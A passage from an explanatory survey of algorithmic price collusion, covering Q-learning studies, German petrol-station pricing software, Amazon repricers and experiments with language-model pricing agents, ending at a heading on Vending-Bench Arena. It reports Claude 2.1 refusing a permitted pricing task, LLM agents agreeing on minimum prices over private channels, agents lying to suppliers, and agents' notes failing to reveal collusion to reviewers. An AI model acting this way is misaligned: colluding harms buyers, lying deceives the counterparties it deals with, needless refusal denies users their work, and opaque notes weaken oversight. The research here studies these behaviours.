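A can do better with a different random rule. For grids of up to 200 prices, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculated that the best such rule brings the average price to roughly 0.74 and earns each seller about 0.37. If A uses this rule and B's algorithm meets a stricter version of the no-regret guarantee, any gain either seller could make by switching algorithms becomes negligible over time.

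They suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include such cases. Hartline thinks only A is behaving non-competitively, but says a regulator may struggle to tell a seller that prices naively from one that is manipulating the market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) replies that the manipulating seller would fail a suitable regret test, since the two sellers cannot both pass it while prices stay high.

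### Trading agents that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found both something like a threat and something like a mistake in the same simulated financial market. In this market, several Q-learning speculators know what an asset is worth and trade on that knowledge. The more aggressively they trade, the closer they push the price to the asset's true value, and the less profit remains for any of them. A cartel would therefore trade cautiously.

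The market also contains noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, and investors who respond to its price but ignore news about its value. With little noise and many such investors, last period's price is a good guide to how hard everyone traded. The agents then learn in roughly this order:

1. While rivals are still choosing at random, aggressive trading pays well, so every agent takes it up.
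2. With everyone trading aggressively, prices move sharply with the asset's value and profits fall. The agents' estimates for aggressive trading fall too.
3. Occasional experiments show that cautious trading earns more after a period in which the price moved only moderately. The agents start trading cautiously in those situations.
4. Cautious trading keeps price movements moderate, which brings the same situations round again. After a sharp movement, aggressive trading still has the best estimate, so the agents go back to it for a while.

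The result resembles a classic cartel strategy in which a suspicious price triggers a period of competition. The agents have no information about who their rivals are or whether they have any.

When noise is high, last period's price reveals too little for this to work, yet the agents still trade too cautiously. Aggressive trades have more variable results. After a bad run of luck, an agent drops the aggressive strategy and stops collecting the evidence that would correct its low estimate of that strategy. After a good run, it keeps using the strategy, and further experience corrects the overestimate. Because only the underestimates persist, aggressive trading gradually disappears. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity", and the threat-like kind collusion through "artificial intelligence".

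An earlier version of Dou and colleagues' paper shows that the two kinds of collusion respond differently to changes in the market. Less noise strengthens the threat-like kind and weakens the kind that comes from biased learning. Giving more weight to future profit strengthens the first and has little effect on the second. These differences are a useful test for other markets. They also give some support to the view that punishment sustained high prices in the pricing experiments, because Calvano and colleagues' agents made only modest profit gains when future profit carried no weight. This result is compatible with the audit if the agents' responses have some deterrent effect, but not enough to stop a seller that plans well.

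### Learning rules that do not collude

Much of this evidence comes from Q-learning, and other methods often behave differently. Mean-based algorithms almost never choose a price once its average past profit is clearly worse than another's. Bichler and colleagues prove that when all sellers in a symmetric market use such algorithms, prices end up at or next to the competitive price. This holds under three standard models of demand, and even if the sellers start at different times. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove a similar result for identical goods, so the high prices in their example depend on one seller not learning this way.

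The proof does not cover several popular methods, so Bichler and colleagues also ran simulations of 250,000 rounds. ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and a faster version of an algorithm called Exp3 all settled close to the competitive price. Among these simpler learners, prices stayed high only when the competing programs all ran the same UCB algorithm. ε-greedy exploration is not safe in general, however, since Banchio and Mantegazza's cooperating agents also used it. The outcome depends on the learning rate, the amount of exploration and the payoffs as well as the algorithm.

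The same caution applies to policy gradient methods, which adjust the probability of each action directly instead of estimating its value. When Arslan and colleagues trained their language model this way without the Q-table, it never reached a collusive outcome. The same learning rule also failed on a simple table, even when they supplied all the information it needed. Q-learning succeeded on that table, so the learning rule was the obstacle, at least within 8,000 rounds of training.

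But proximal policy optimisation is a more elaborate policy gradient method, and the agents that Frick trained with it kept prices high while ignoring their rivals. Arslan and colleagues count an outcome as collusive only if, after one agent is forced to cut its price, its rival cuts its own price and then raises it again. Frick's agents would not have met this test, however high their prices were.

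### What the sceptics say, and what buyers pay

Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, points out that colluding means having a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues rule out any agreement in their abstract. This is a fair point about ordinary English, but it leaves open whether the simulated traders earn more than they would under competition.

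Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel raise a more substantial objection in the abstract of *Artificial Collusion*, their paper in the Tinbergen Institute's *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026). They stress how much the experiments synchronise the sellers, who use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. Firms would probably need an explicit agreement to arrange that. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel see no reason yet for competition agencies to be very suspicious of pricing software, except where firms use it to run a cartel or write it with collusion in mind.

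The results on mixed algorithms support them. Bichler and colleagues cite a count of more than 130 companies offering 185 pricing algorithms in 2021, so two competitors may well use different ones. But firms can also end up with the same software, without any agreement, by buying from the same supplier. Dou and colleagues say identical algorithms help both kinds of collusion in their market but aren't necessary.

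They also doubt that a trading firm would upgrade to exploit its rivals' mistakes, because the rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would shrink. This may be true, but it requires the firms to foresee each other's reactions and hold back. In that case, the people choosing the software are tacitly colluding, and the software did not discover the collusion by itself.

The sceptics have good reason to say that these experiments do not show software forming cartels in real markets. They are less convincing if they conclude that high prices from bad learning do not matter. Bichler and colleagues quote the reply that buyers pay more whether the cause is collusion or bad learning. In the market that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited, buyers paid an average of 1.78, about a fifth more than the competitive price of 1.47, even though almost every seller could have profited from undercutting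 with a better plan.

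## Petrol stations in Germany and other evidence from real markets

Evidence from real markets has to come mostly from the prices themselves, because researchers can't freeze a petrol station's pricing policy and try every possible price against it, as they can with a simulated seller. The best-known study of this kind, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it.

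German stations must report each price change within a minute to a public authority, which passes it on to price-comparison apps. The government introduced this rule in 2013 to help drivers find cheap petrol, but it also lets a station's software track rivals' prices. An earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), covers about 16,000 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. It defines a station's margin as its price minus value added tax and the regional wholesale price. The researchers had no sales data, so they could not calculate profits or a profit gain like the one in the simulations.

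### Finding the software from the prices

Stations don't announce that they have bought pricing software, so Assad and colleagues looked for the week in which each station's behaviour changed. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, list four markers in their summary of the accepted version:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it reacted to competitors' price changes
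- how strongly its prices responded to crude oil shocks
- how strongly they responded to local weather

For each marker, the researchers tested every week as a possible break and picked the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a change. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. For example, a station would count if it went from four price changes a day to nine in early July 2017 and began reacting to rivals within minutes two weeks later. If the second change had come in November, the station would not count unless another marker had also shifted in the summer.

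About 20 per cent of stations qualified as adopters. Most breaks came in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available, judging by vendors' promotional material. This timing is good evidence that the method detects adoption, though it must still misclassify some stations. A station that adopted before 2016 would show no break and count as a non-adopter, and a new manager could shift two markers without any software. Such errors probably make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

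### Stations that choose to adopt

Comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading, because an ambitious manager might buy software and also raise margins in other ways. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, something that affects whether a station adopts but should have no other connection to its margins. Their instrument was the brand headquarters' decision about the software. A brand that supports the software can offer training or subsidies, which make adoption cheaper for all its stations, regardless of conditions at any one of them.

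Headquarters' decisions are not public either, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software. The estimate then relies on differences in adoption that come from the brand rather than the local manager. This is sensible, but it could fail if brands that promoted the software also changed their pricing policy in another way at the same time. As a check, the 2021 draft used the quality of local broadband instead, since most of the software runs in the cloud. The estimates were similar, though somewhat larger.

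### What happened to margins

Adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average, according to Clark and Ershov. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40 per cent higher where all the stations had adopted than where none had.

The estimated effects changed between versions. The working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) reported 9 per cent for stations with competitors and 28 per cent for two-station markets where both adopted, figures that are still quoted. The 2021 draft used three markers instead of four, counted about 30 per cent of stations as adopters, and estimated the effects at 9 and 38 per cent. The pattern was the same in each version, so it deserves more confidence than any one percentage.

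The 2021 draft also gives the effects in cents per litre, which are easier to picture:

| Stations in the market | Who adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No statistically significant change |
| Two | One station | No change |
| Two | Both stations | Up 3.2 cents per litre |

Prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank, where both stations adopted. The highest prices fell slightly after adoption at stations with no rival in their postcode.

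Pricing software can raise margins without affecting competition, for instance by predicting demand or wholesale costs better, but that would also raise margins in single-station markets. Margins there showed no clear increase, which suggests that the software changed how stations competed with each other.

That still doesn't mean it colluded. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show that simple pricing rules can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. Suppose one seller can update its price much faster than the other. The slower seller knows its rival will respond to any price cut almost at once, so it has less reason to make one. This raises prices without either seller having to punish the other. This explanation doesn't fit the German data well, because it predicts higher prices when only one seller gets faster software, and Assad and colleagues found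 no change in that case. But Brown and MacKay's model also allows both sellers to use rules that respond to each other's prices, and that version is harder to rule out.

### The year before margins rose

The strongest hint that the software learned to keep prices up is how long it took to have an effect. In the 2021 draft, margins in two-station markets did not begin to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted it. A fixed rule built into the software should have worked much sooner.

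In 2015, Shell promised its loyalty-card holders in Germany that its stations would match the lowest price among the ten nearest competitors. Other researchers found that this raised average petrol prices very quickly. A competitor had less to gain from undercutting Shell once Shell was certain to match it. So a matching rule designed by people softened competition in this market in less than a year.

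Once both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. These changes came at about the same time as the higher margins. Assad and colleagues infer that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable because the rival always follows.

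The researchers identified adopters partly by their faster reactions to rivals, so the finding that adopters responded faster to price cuts partly reflects how they were selected. The difference between their responses to cuts and rises does not, and it is the more informative finding. A seller that simply chose the best price for the moment would often follow a rival's increase as well.

People might also have done the learning. Frick notes that the timescale in the German data, a couple of years, matches earlier findings on how long human petrol sellers take to coordinate. Managers may have needed a year to trust the software, adjust its settings or notice that their discounts no longer won customers. By contrast, simulated Q-learners that changed prices once an hour would need decades. Vendors say they train their software on past data before using it, which could shorten the process,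 but nobody outside those companies knows by how much.

### Online sellers who picked the rule

Sellers on Amazon often use repricing software, which changes their prices automatically as competitors change theirs. The strategy is easier to see here because a person selects it from a short menu. A basic program undercuts the cheapest competitor by a small amount until it reaches a minimum price that the seller has set.

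Repricing tools are good for buyers, at least at first. Musolff (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, found that sellers cut their prices by about 17 per cent when they started using the tools, and that market prices fell by nearly 10 per cent. But two programs that keep undercutting each other can end up at their minimum prices, so software companies added a "resetting" option that regularly raises the seller's price to encourage competitors to raise theirs.

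Suppose seller A always charges a cent less than seller B, down to a minimum of €20. B undercuts A in the same way, but raises its price to €30 whenever the price reaches €22. A then raises its price to €29.99, and the price slowly falls again. The average price is about €26, even though A's owner only asked the program to undercut.

Musolff found that after a seller adopted resetting, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 per cent on products with fewer than six serious competitors. In Musolff's model, the average price over a resetting cycle is the monopoly price. But these cycles were still fairly rare, even among products with at least one seller using repricing software.

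Tacit coordination is a reasonable name for the result, but the software didn't discover it. A vendor designed the reset to avoid price wars, and a seller switched it on. The program just carried out the plan around the clock and never abandoned it.

### How much pricing software learns

There is less evidence on programs that learn for themselves. The literature survey in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices "now substantial". The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is more cautious. Its *AI and collusion* (2026) counts only "a few real-world, empirical studies" among those that support concern about algorithmic collusion, and names two, the German petrol study and Musolff's. The two assessments are compatible. There is decent evidence that some pricing software raises prices, but neither study the CMA names observes a self-learning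 program at work.

Such programs exist. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, cite a finding that 27 per cent of repricing companies describe their algorithms as self-learning. These are the companies' own descriptions, though, and "self-learning" can mean many things. Sellers also may not always want such a program. Wang (2023) estimated shoppers' behaviour from individual records at a large e-commerce platform, then simulated competition among sellers facing those shoppers. Simple rules earned more than reinforcement learning when the competitors used reinforcement learning.

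Normann and colleagues tested what happens when people can choose whether to use a collusive algorithm. They recruited 300 participants to play as firms in two-seller markets. The algorithm was a frozen Q-learner that had learned to collude in simulations. It charged the monopoly price of 4 as long as both sellers did. After a price cut it charged 1, and it returned to 4 once both sellers had charged 1 for a round.

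A participant who undercut it by charging 3 earned 210 over two rounds, less than the 240 from staying at the monopoly price.

One group of 100 participants set their own prices throughout. Another 100 could hand over all pricing decisions to an algorithm at the start of each of five games, and the last 100 could take the algorithm's advice but override it. Between 45 and 86 per cent of those offered the algorithm used it, depending on the group and game. More used it when they could override it, but use declined in both groups as participants gained experience.

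In the first game, prices were highest in the group that could hand full control to the algorithm. By the last game, both groups with access to the algorithm had lower prices than the group without it. People kept overriding its advice or undercutting its prices, which made it less attractive to use.

This is a useful warning against assuming that an algorithm that colludes with a copy of itself will raise prices wherever firms can buy it. It is less clear how far the warning applies to petrol, because one vendor says that 80 to 90 per cent of station owners keep its default settings, and a brand's headquarters may be more patient than a laboratory participant.

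### What prices can't reveal

Very different programs can produce the same price pattern, so prices alone would not show which kind of program produced it. Klein's Q-learners sometimes produced long price declines followed by sudden jumps, though they had no instructions about resetting. Musolff's sellers got similar cycles by choosing a minimum, a maximum and a reset.

Chica and colleagues point out that learning inside the algorithms cannot be observed in the German study either. They offer their own account, in which Q-learners get stuck at high prices, as one possible explanation. Assad and colleagues tried to find out how the software worked, but vendors disclose very little. The most detailed description came from a2i Systems, a Danish company whose method came from research on getting children to move more at playgrounds. Its program uses a neural network to predict results from prices,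 sales, traffic and other conditions, then sets prices to meet the station's goals.

The description is not detailed enough to tell whether such a program could learn to collude. A program that learns only from rivals' past behaviour and picks the best price for the moment cannot reach a collusive equilibrium, according to a result by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts that Assad and colleagues cite. A program that experiments and plans ahead might reach one. The a2i software seems closer to the first kind, although the description also hints that it plans a day's prices together. a2i also told the researchers that it had never operated in Germany, although a German trade magazine had reported that its software was available there.

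Fast reactions may have been enough to raise margins without the software learning anything about collusion. If a station cuts its price at noon and its rival notices at six, it gets six hours of extra customers. If the rival's program responds in five minutes, the cut is hardly worth making. The delay before margins rose is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out, since stations would still have needed time to discover that their price cuts no longer worked.

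Prices are even weaker evidence of intent. Vendors advertised that their software would maximise long-term revenue, and one promised to help stations avoid price wars. A station owner could read these claims as promising better forecasting or less competition, and the prices might look the same either way. Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software firms or petrol brands they name.

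Margins also need to be interpreted with care, because many things besides software affect them. Petrol margins rose by about six cents a litre after new German fuel-price rules took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE, 2026). That is nearly twice the estimated effect of both stations in a small market adopting software. The data also do not show whether competing stations bought their software from the same company. If they did, the software's design could have coordinated them without either program learning to do so. Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to find out by carrying out a census of petrol-pricing software.

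## Language models asked to set prices

A seller can automate its pricing without buying specialist software by describing its product to a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and asking for a new price every day. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested this with two competing sellers. Within 300 rounds the models were setting prices well above the competitive level, though they were told only to pursue profit. Later experiments found the same with newer models, but the size of the effect varies greatly with the wording of the instructions, the information the agents receive and the models they compete against.

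### How a language model agent differs from a Q-learner

Unlike a Q-learner, which starts with no information about markets, a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text, including textbook accounts of competition. Fish and colleagues asked agents that had no sales data yet whether charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, and all 40 answers were yes.

The two also adapt in different ways. A Q-learner rewrites a cell of its table after every round. The language model's internal numbers stay fixed throughout the experiment, and it keeps no memory from one request to the next. It can respond to events only because each request contains a written record of them. In Fish and colleagues' set-up, every request contains:

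- a short paragraph stating the agent's goal
- the cost of each unit, and a price above which nobody will buy
- both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, with the agent's own sales and profits
- the plans and insights that the agent wrote down in the previous round
- a request to explain its reasoning, rewrite those notes and name a price

In a test with only one seller, all 12 agents found the monopoly price when they could read their old notes, but only six of 12 did when the researchers erased the notes after each round.

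At one price change an hour, 300 rounds take less than two weeks, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners would need almost a century. The objection that learning is too slow to matter is therefore weak when applied to language models.

### Two versions of the instructions

Fish and colleagues used the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues, with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. They chose GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, because it was the only one of five candidates that reliably found the best price when it was the only seller. Another candidate, Claude 2.1, refused to continue in two of its three runs, in one case on the grounds that its advice might manipulate prices.

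The agents could not communicate except through their prices. All of them had the same top priority, which was to maximise the user's profit in the long run, and all were free to explore different strategies. The researchers then varied the rest of the paragraph:

- The cautious version told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability".
- The undercutting version encouraged risky or aggressive experiments, and reminded the agent that a price below its competitor's usually sells more.

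Neither version of the instructions mentions cooperation, yet both led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. With the undercutting version, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, and the profit gain was about 0.55. With the cautious version, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information, since those without it also knew that lower prices sell more, but it seems to have changed what they paid attention to.

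When the two sellers used different versions, both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent with the undercutting version charged less and earned more than its rival. The cautious wording is therefore risky for a seller that can't count on its competitor using it too.

Fish and colleagues also told some agents that profit now is always better than profit later, which in theory should make undercutting more tempting. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. In a separate auction experiment, two bidders valued an item equally, so competition should have pushed both to bid its full value. Agents reminded that lower winning bids mean higher profits each kept 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents reminded that higher bids win more often. Both reminders are true, and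 a business owner could write either in good faith.

These results come from an old model, but Fish and colleagues repeated the cautious version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model that OpenAI had released two months earlier. It still kept prices high when asked only for profit. Prices averaged 1.79, with a profit gain of about 0.43.

### Whether fear of a price war kept prices up

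Fish and colleagues could read the agents' notes, a kind of evidence that a Q-table can't provide. Of 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all about avoiding one. About 60 per cent of them came from agents with the cautious instructions.

A model's stated reasons may have nothing to do with its choices, so the researchers tested whether the sentences in an agent's plans affected its prices. They returned to an early round of a finished run, replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and asked it for a price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher than in the original runs. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower. Both tests erased the insights, so the erasure alone can't explain the opposite results.

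The notes influence the prices only slightly. The gap between the competitive and monopoly prices is 0.45, more than ten times the effect of the inserted sentences. Fish and colleagues say only that worry about price wars is part of the explanation.

Fish and colleagues also looked for punishment in the prices themselves. When a rival cut its price by ten cents, agents with the cautious instructions charged about one cent less in the next round, and agents with the undercutting instructions about a fifth of a cent less. They consider this consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, but the flaw that Arslan and colleagues identified applies here too. In this market, a seller that cared only about the current round would lower its price by about four cents in response. The agents' cuts were smaller, so these figures are weak evidence of punishment.

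The language models write in their notes that they expect retaliation, and changing that expectation changes the price they set. The evidence that they actually retaliate is weaker than it is for Q-learners.

### Agents with a private channel

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes a pricing game with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit and paying the same wholesale price. In some versions, the agents could also talk through a private channel. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

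This is explicit collusion in the ordinary sense. Anthropic supplied the channel but did not ask the agents to fix prices with it. Models other than Claude have colluded too. A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels in a simulated auction. Agents running simulated vending machine businesses have also colluded by email.

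When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public price board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but identical prices alone don't establish it. Sellers with the same costs would also match each other at the competitive price, and Anthropic doesn't compare the agents' prices with the competitive price.

The company suspects that agents built on the same model coordinate easily because they tend to make the same choices. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a computer game independently gave their copy of the code the same name. But similarity doesn't always help them. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all stopped cooperating at the same moment and everyone's rewards collapsed.

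### Sellers with different aims and information

If similarity between sellers helps keep prices high, those prices may not survive among real sellers, who have different goals, data and software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, in the same two-seller market. They ran each set-up ten times for up to 1,000 rounds.

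Two agents instructed to use a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, which is 22 per cent above the competitive price. They took 195 rounds to settle, including the 100 rounds of nearly equal prices that the researchers required to count a market as settled. Two agents with a discount factor of zero, meaning only the current round counts, settled at the competitive price. This is consistent with Fish and colleagues' result, because a seller can prefer early profit and still care a lot about later profit.

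The average price fell to 1.62, 10 per cent above the competitive level, when one agent was patient and the other cared only about the current round. It fell to 1.58, 7 per cent above the competitive level, when both were patient but only one could see its rival's past prices.

Keppo and colleagues had predicted the effect of hidden prices with a simple model. Take the earlier example of two sellers with profits of 10 at the high price, 15 when undercutting and 5 after retaliation. If the other seller notices a cut with probability ρ, the high price holds when

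δ ≥ (15 − 10) ÷ [(15 − 10) + ρ × (10 − 5)]

If the other seller always notices a price cut, the threshold for the discount factor δ is 0.5, as before. It rises to 0.67 if the other seller notices half the time, and to 0.91 if it notices one time in ten. In one typical run, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own at 1.60 even when the other agent tried charging more. The other agent then lowered its price to 1.55 and stayed there.

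Prices were within 2 per cent of the competitive level when a language model was paired with a Q-learner that had finished training, and 8 per cent above it when the Q-learner kept learning. Keppo and colleagues conclude, mainly because prices never settled, that mixing algorithms prevents collusion entirely. But buyers pay the extra 8 per cent whether or not prices are stable, and it is slightly more than the extra they paid in the market with unequal information.

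Pairing models of different sizes did not prevent high prices. A larger and a smaller version of the model settled at 1.78, nearly as high as two large ones, although they took more than twice as long to get there.

Keppo and colleagues understate the markups in markets with more than two sellers. They compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers.

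| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Markup reported | Markup after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| Five | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers reached a price of 2.00, exactly the monopoly price in a three-seller market. Because 2.00 is a round number, the agents may have reached it without calculating the monopoly price. Prices fell with a fourth and fifth seller, as standard theory predicts, but even with five sellers they were not close to the competitive level.

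How fragile the collusion is also depends on the model. Keppo and colleagues repeated the two-seller tests with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, in five runs each. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, well above the monopoly price. Unequal patience lowered this to 2.00 and unequal information to 2.09, as predicted, but both prices were still above the monopoly level. Two agents told to care only about the current round charged 1.05, barely more than cost, when 1.47 would have earned them much more. This model seems to have responded to its instructions with a generally aggressive or accommodating approach, and taken it too far.

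### Four developers' models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects*, by Jun Yeong Lee, mixed models from different developers. Each market had four sellers using the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lee ran every combination in the table 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. In the mixed pairs, each model ran two of the four sellers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

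| Models in the market | Profit gain | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
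| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The GPT-only markets show why profit gain can mislead. Profits there were below the competitive level because prices had drifted so high that many buyers bought nothing, and buyers were worse off than they would have been under a cartel.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average profit gain across all mixed markets was 0.31, compared with 0.40 for markets with a single model, and chance could explain the difference. The market with all four models was much more competitive than the single-model average. Gemini and Claude together produced the highest profit gain of all, but the results for particular pairs are less certain after accounting for the number of comparisons.

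Lee traces much of the pattern to opening prices. Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models nearly stopped changing them. Prices in markets with Gemini started higher and usually settled higher too.

In markets with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged more but gained less, with an average price of 1.85 and a profit gain of 0.59, compared with 1.79 and 0.87 for the DeepSeek sellers. Across the mixed pairs, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Economists call this pattern price leadership. One firm keeps its price high, and its rivals take its customers by charging slightly less. An investigator who looked for the seller that gained most would therefore find a follower rather than the leader.

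Price leadership also fits the data better than punishment does. After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time. For Claude agents, the figure was 18 per cent. Prices stayed high partly because the agents had largely stopped reacting to each other, which is nearly the opposite of a reward-punishment scheme.

The agents' prices were hard to predict from their notes. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of rounds, far more than any other model, yet DeepSeek markets had fairly low prices. GPT agents had the highest prices but almost never mentioned collusion or cooperation, so anyone looking for collusion by reading the notes would have missed their markets.

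Lee used a single set of instructions and switched off or minimised the models' reasoning, so the ranking may not apply to larger models or to the next versions of these ones. The finding that a mix of developers doesn't guarantee competition is more likely to hold.

### What the agent gets to see

A firm that uses a language model also decides how often to ask it for a price and what to put in each request. *How language model agents reshape price competition*, by Martin Bichler and three colleagues in Munich, examines those decisions. In their main experiments, two sellers offer identical goods, and the seller with the lower price gets every customer. Most standard learning algorithms end up pricing close to cost in this market, though some take millions of rounds to do so.

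Some language model agents saw every past price, including their rival's, and chose a new price each round. These agents kept prices high even here. Other agents saw only a summary of their own results, and every 25 rounds they chose a set of prices with a probability for each. When two of these other agents competed, prices fell quickly towards cost.

The Munich researchers then changed one feature at a time in the market with differentiated goods. Having the agents choose probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices most, although results varied a lot over the five runs of each version. Between 96 and 99 per cent of the agents' notes discussed the competitor when the agents had full histories and could see the rival's price, compared with 3 to 6 per cent when they had summaries and could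 not. The rest of the notes in the latter case were mostly about which prices had sold well.

In one simple run, an agent quickly began to use what it saw, charging exactly the same price as its rival from the third round on. The rival followed a fixed rule, raising its price by one step after a round with a sale and lowering it by one step after a round without one. Because the two charged the same price, they split the customers, so the rival made sales and kept raising its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the maximum price in round 21 and stayed there.

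The researchers avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They recommend that anyone checking these agents look at how a firm has set them up, as well as at the model and its instructions. This is sensible because the same kind of model can produce nearly competitive or nearly monopoly prices depending on whether it sees a rival's price list.

### Does a model that has read about cartels discover collusion?

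None of these agents was told to keep prices up. But their training data almost certainly included accounts of price wars and cartels, and of how firms gain by avoiding price wars and joining cartels. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that public documents on competition law, perhaps including papers like theirs, directly influence how a model sets prices. If so, every new cartel case adds to that material. They leave the question open because researchers can't yet reliably trace a model's output to particular documents in its training data.

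In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) count cooperation as spontaneous only if agents come to see its benefits during the interaction, not if it comes from earlier knowledge or training to be cooperative. They therefore kept phrases such as "price war" out of their instructions. This precaution is reasonable, but it can't remove the idea from the model. Fish and colleagues didn't mention price wars in their instructions either, and their agents still wrote about them.

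Some of the behaviour does seem scripted. In four of the 20 Gemini-only markets, all the sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, and each earned less than half of what it would have under competition. The sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. An agent that had discovered cooperation by finding that it raised profits would be unlikely to stay at that price.

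The models can also learn from results. When Keppo and colleagues gave a single seller no information about demand, it settled within 1 per cent of the monopoly price after 224 rounds of trial and error. The agents in these experiments probably started from familiar ideas about competition and then adjusted to the profits they saw.

In most of these cases, the language models therefore applied a known idea without being asked to, rather than discovering it. Keppo and colleagues argue that for policy it makes no difference whether an agent reasons its way to a high price or recalls one.

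Collusive pricing could spread more easily among language models because they don't need to have trained together. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners did badly with new partners, but Gemini and Claude, which come from different companies, reached stable prices in every run of Lee's experiment, with a profit gain of 0.92. Training on human writing may give such models enough in common to keep prices high with an unfamiliar competitor.

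## Simulated vending machine businesses that formed cartels

Most of the language models in those pricing experiments could do little except set prices, but an agent that runs a whole business can also write to its competitors. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI models, lets agents do this in Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. In games between February and July 2026, models repeatedly agreed on prices with rivals. In September, three newer models never did, though all three lied to suppliers.

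### What the instructions ask for

Each agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its machine. It finds wholesalers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and handles refund requests. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which describes both the single-player test and the arena. Some of the simulated suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, so the test includes hard bargaining. Agents in the arena may trade and cooperate, but each gets its own score.

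The instructions tell the agent that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. Andon Labs used harsher instructions in the arena version for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. They warned that "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating" and that the others "will be shut down", according to *Andon Labs*, a page of notes on the model's safety report.

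None of these lines mentions price agreements, but the threat of shutdown gives an agent a reason to earn more than its rivals as well as to earn a lot. A cartel raises everyone's balance, so an agent's best plan may be to join one and then undercut it. The fixed end date also encourages undercutting, because nobody can punish a price cut made on the last day.

### Agreements made and broken

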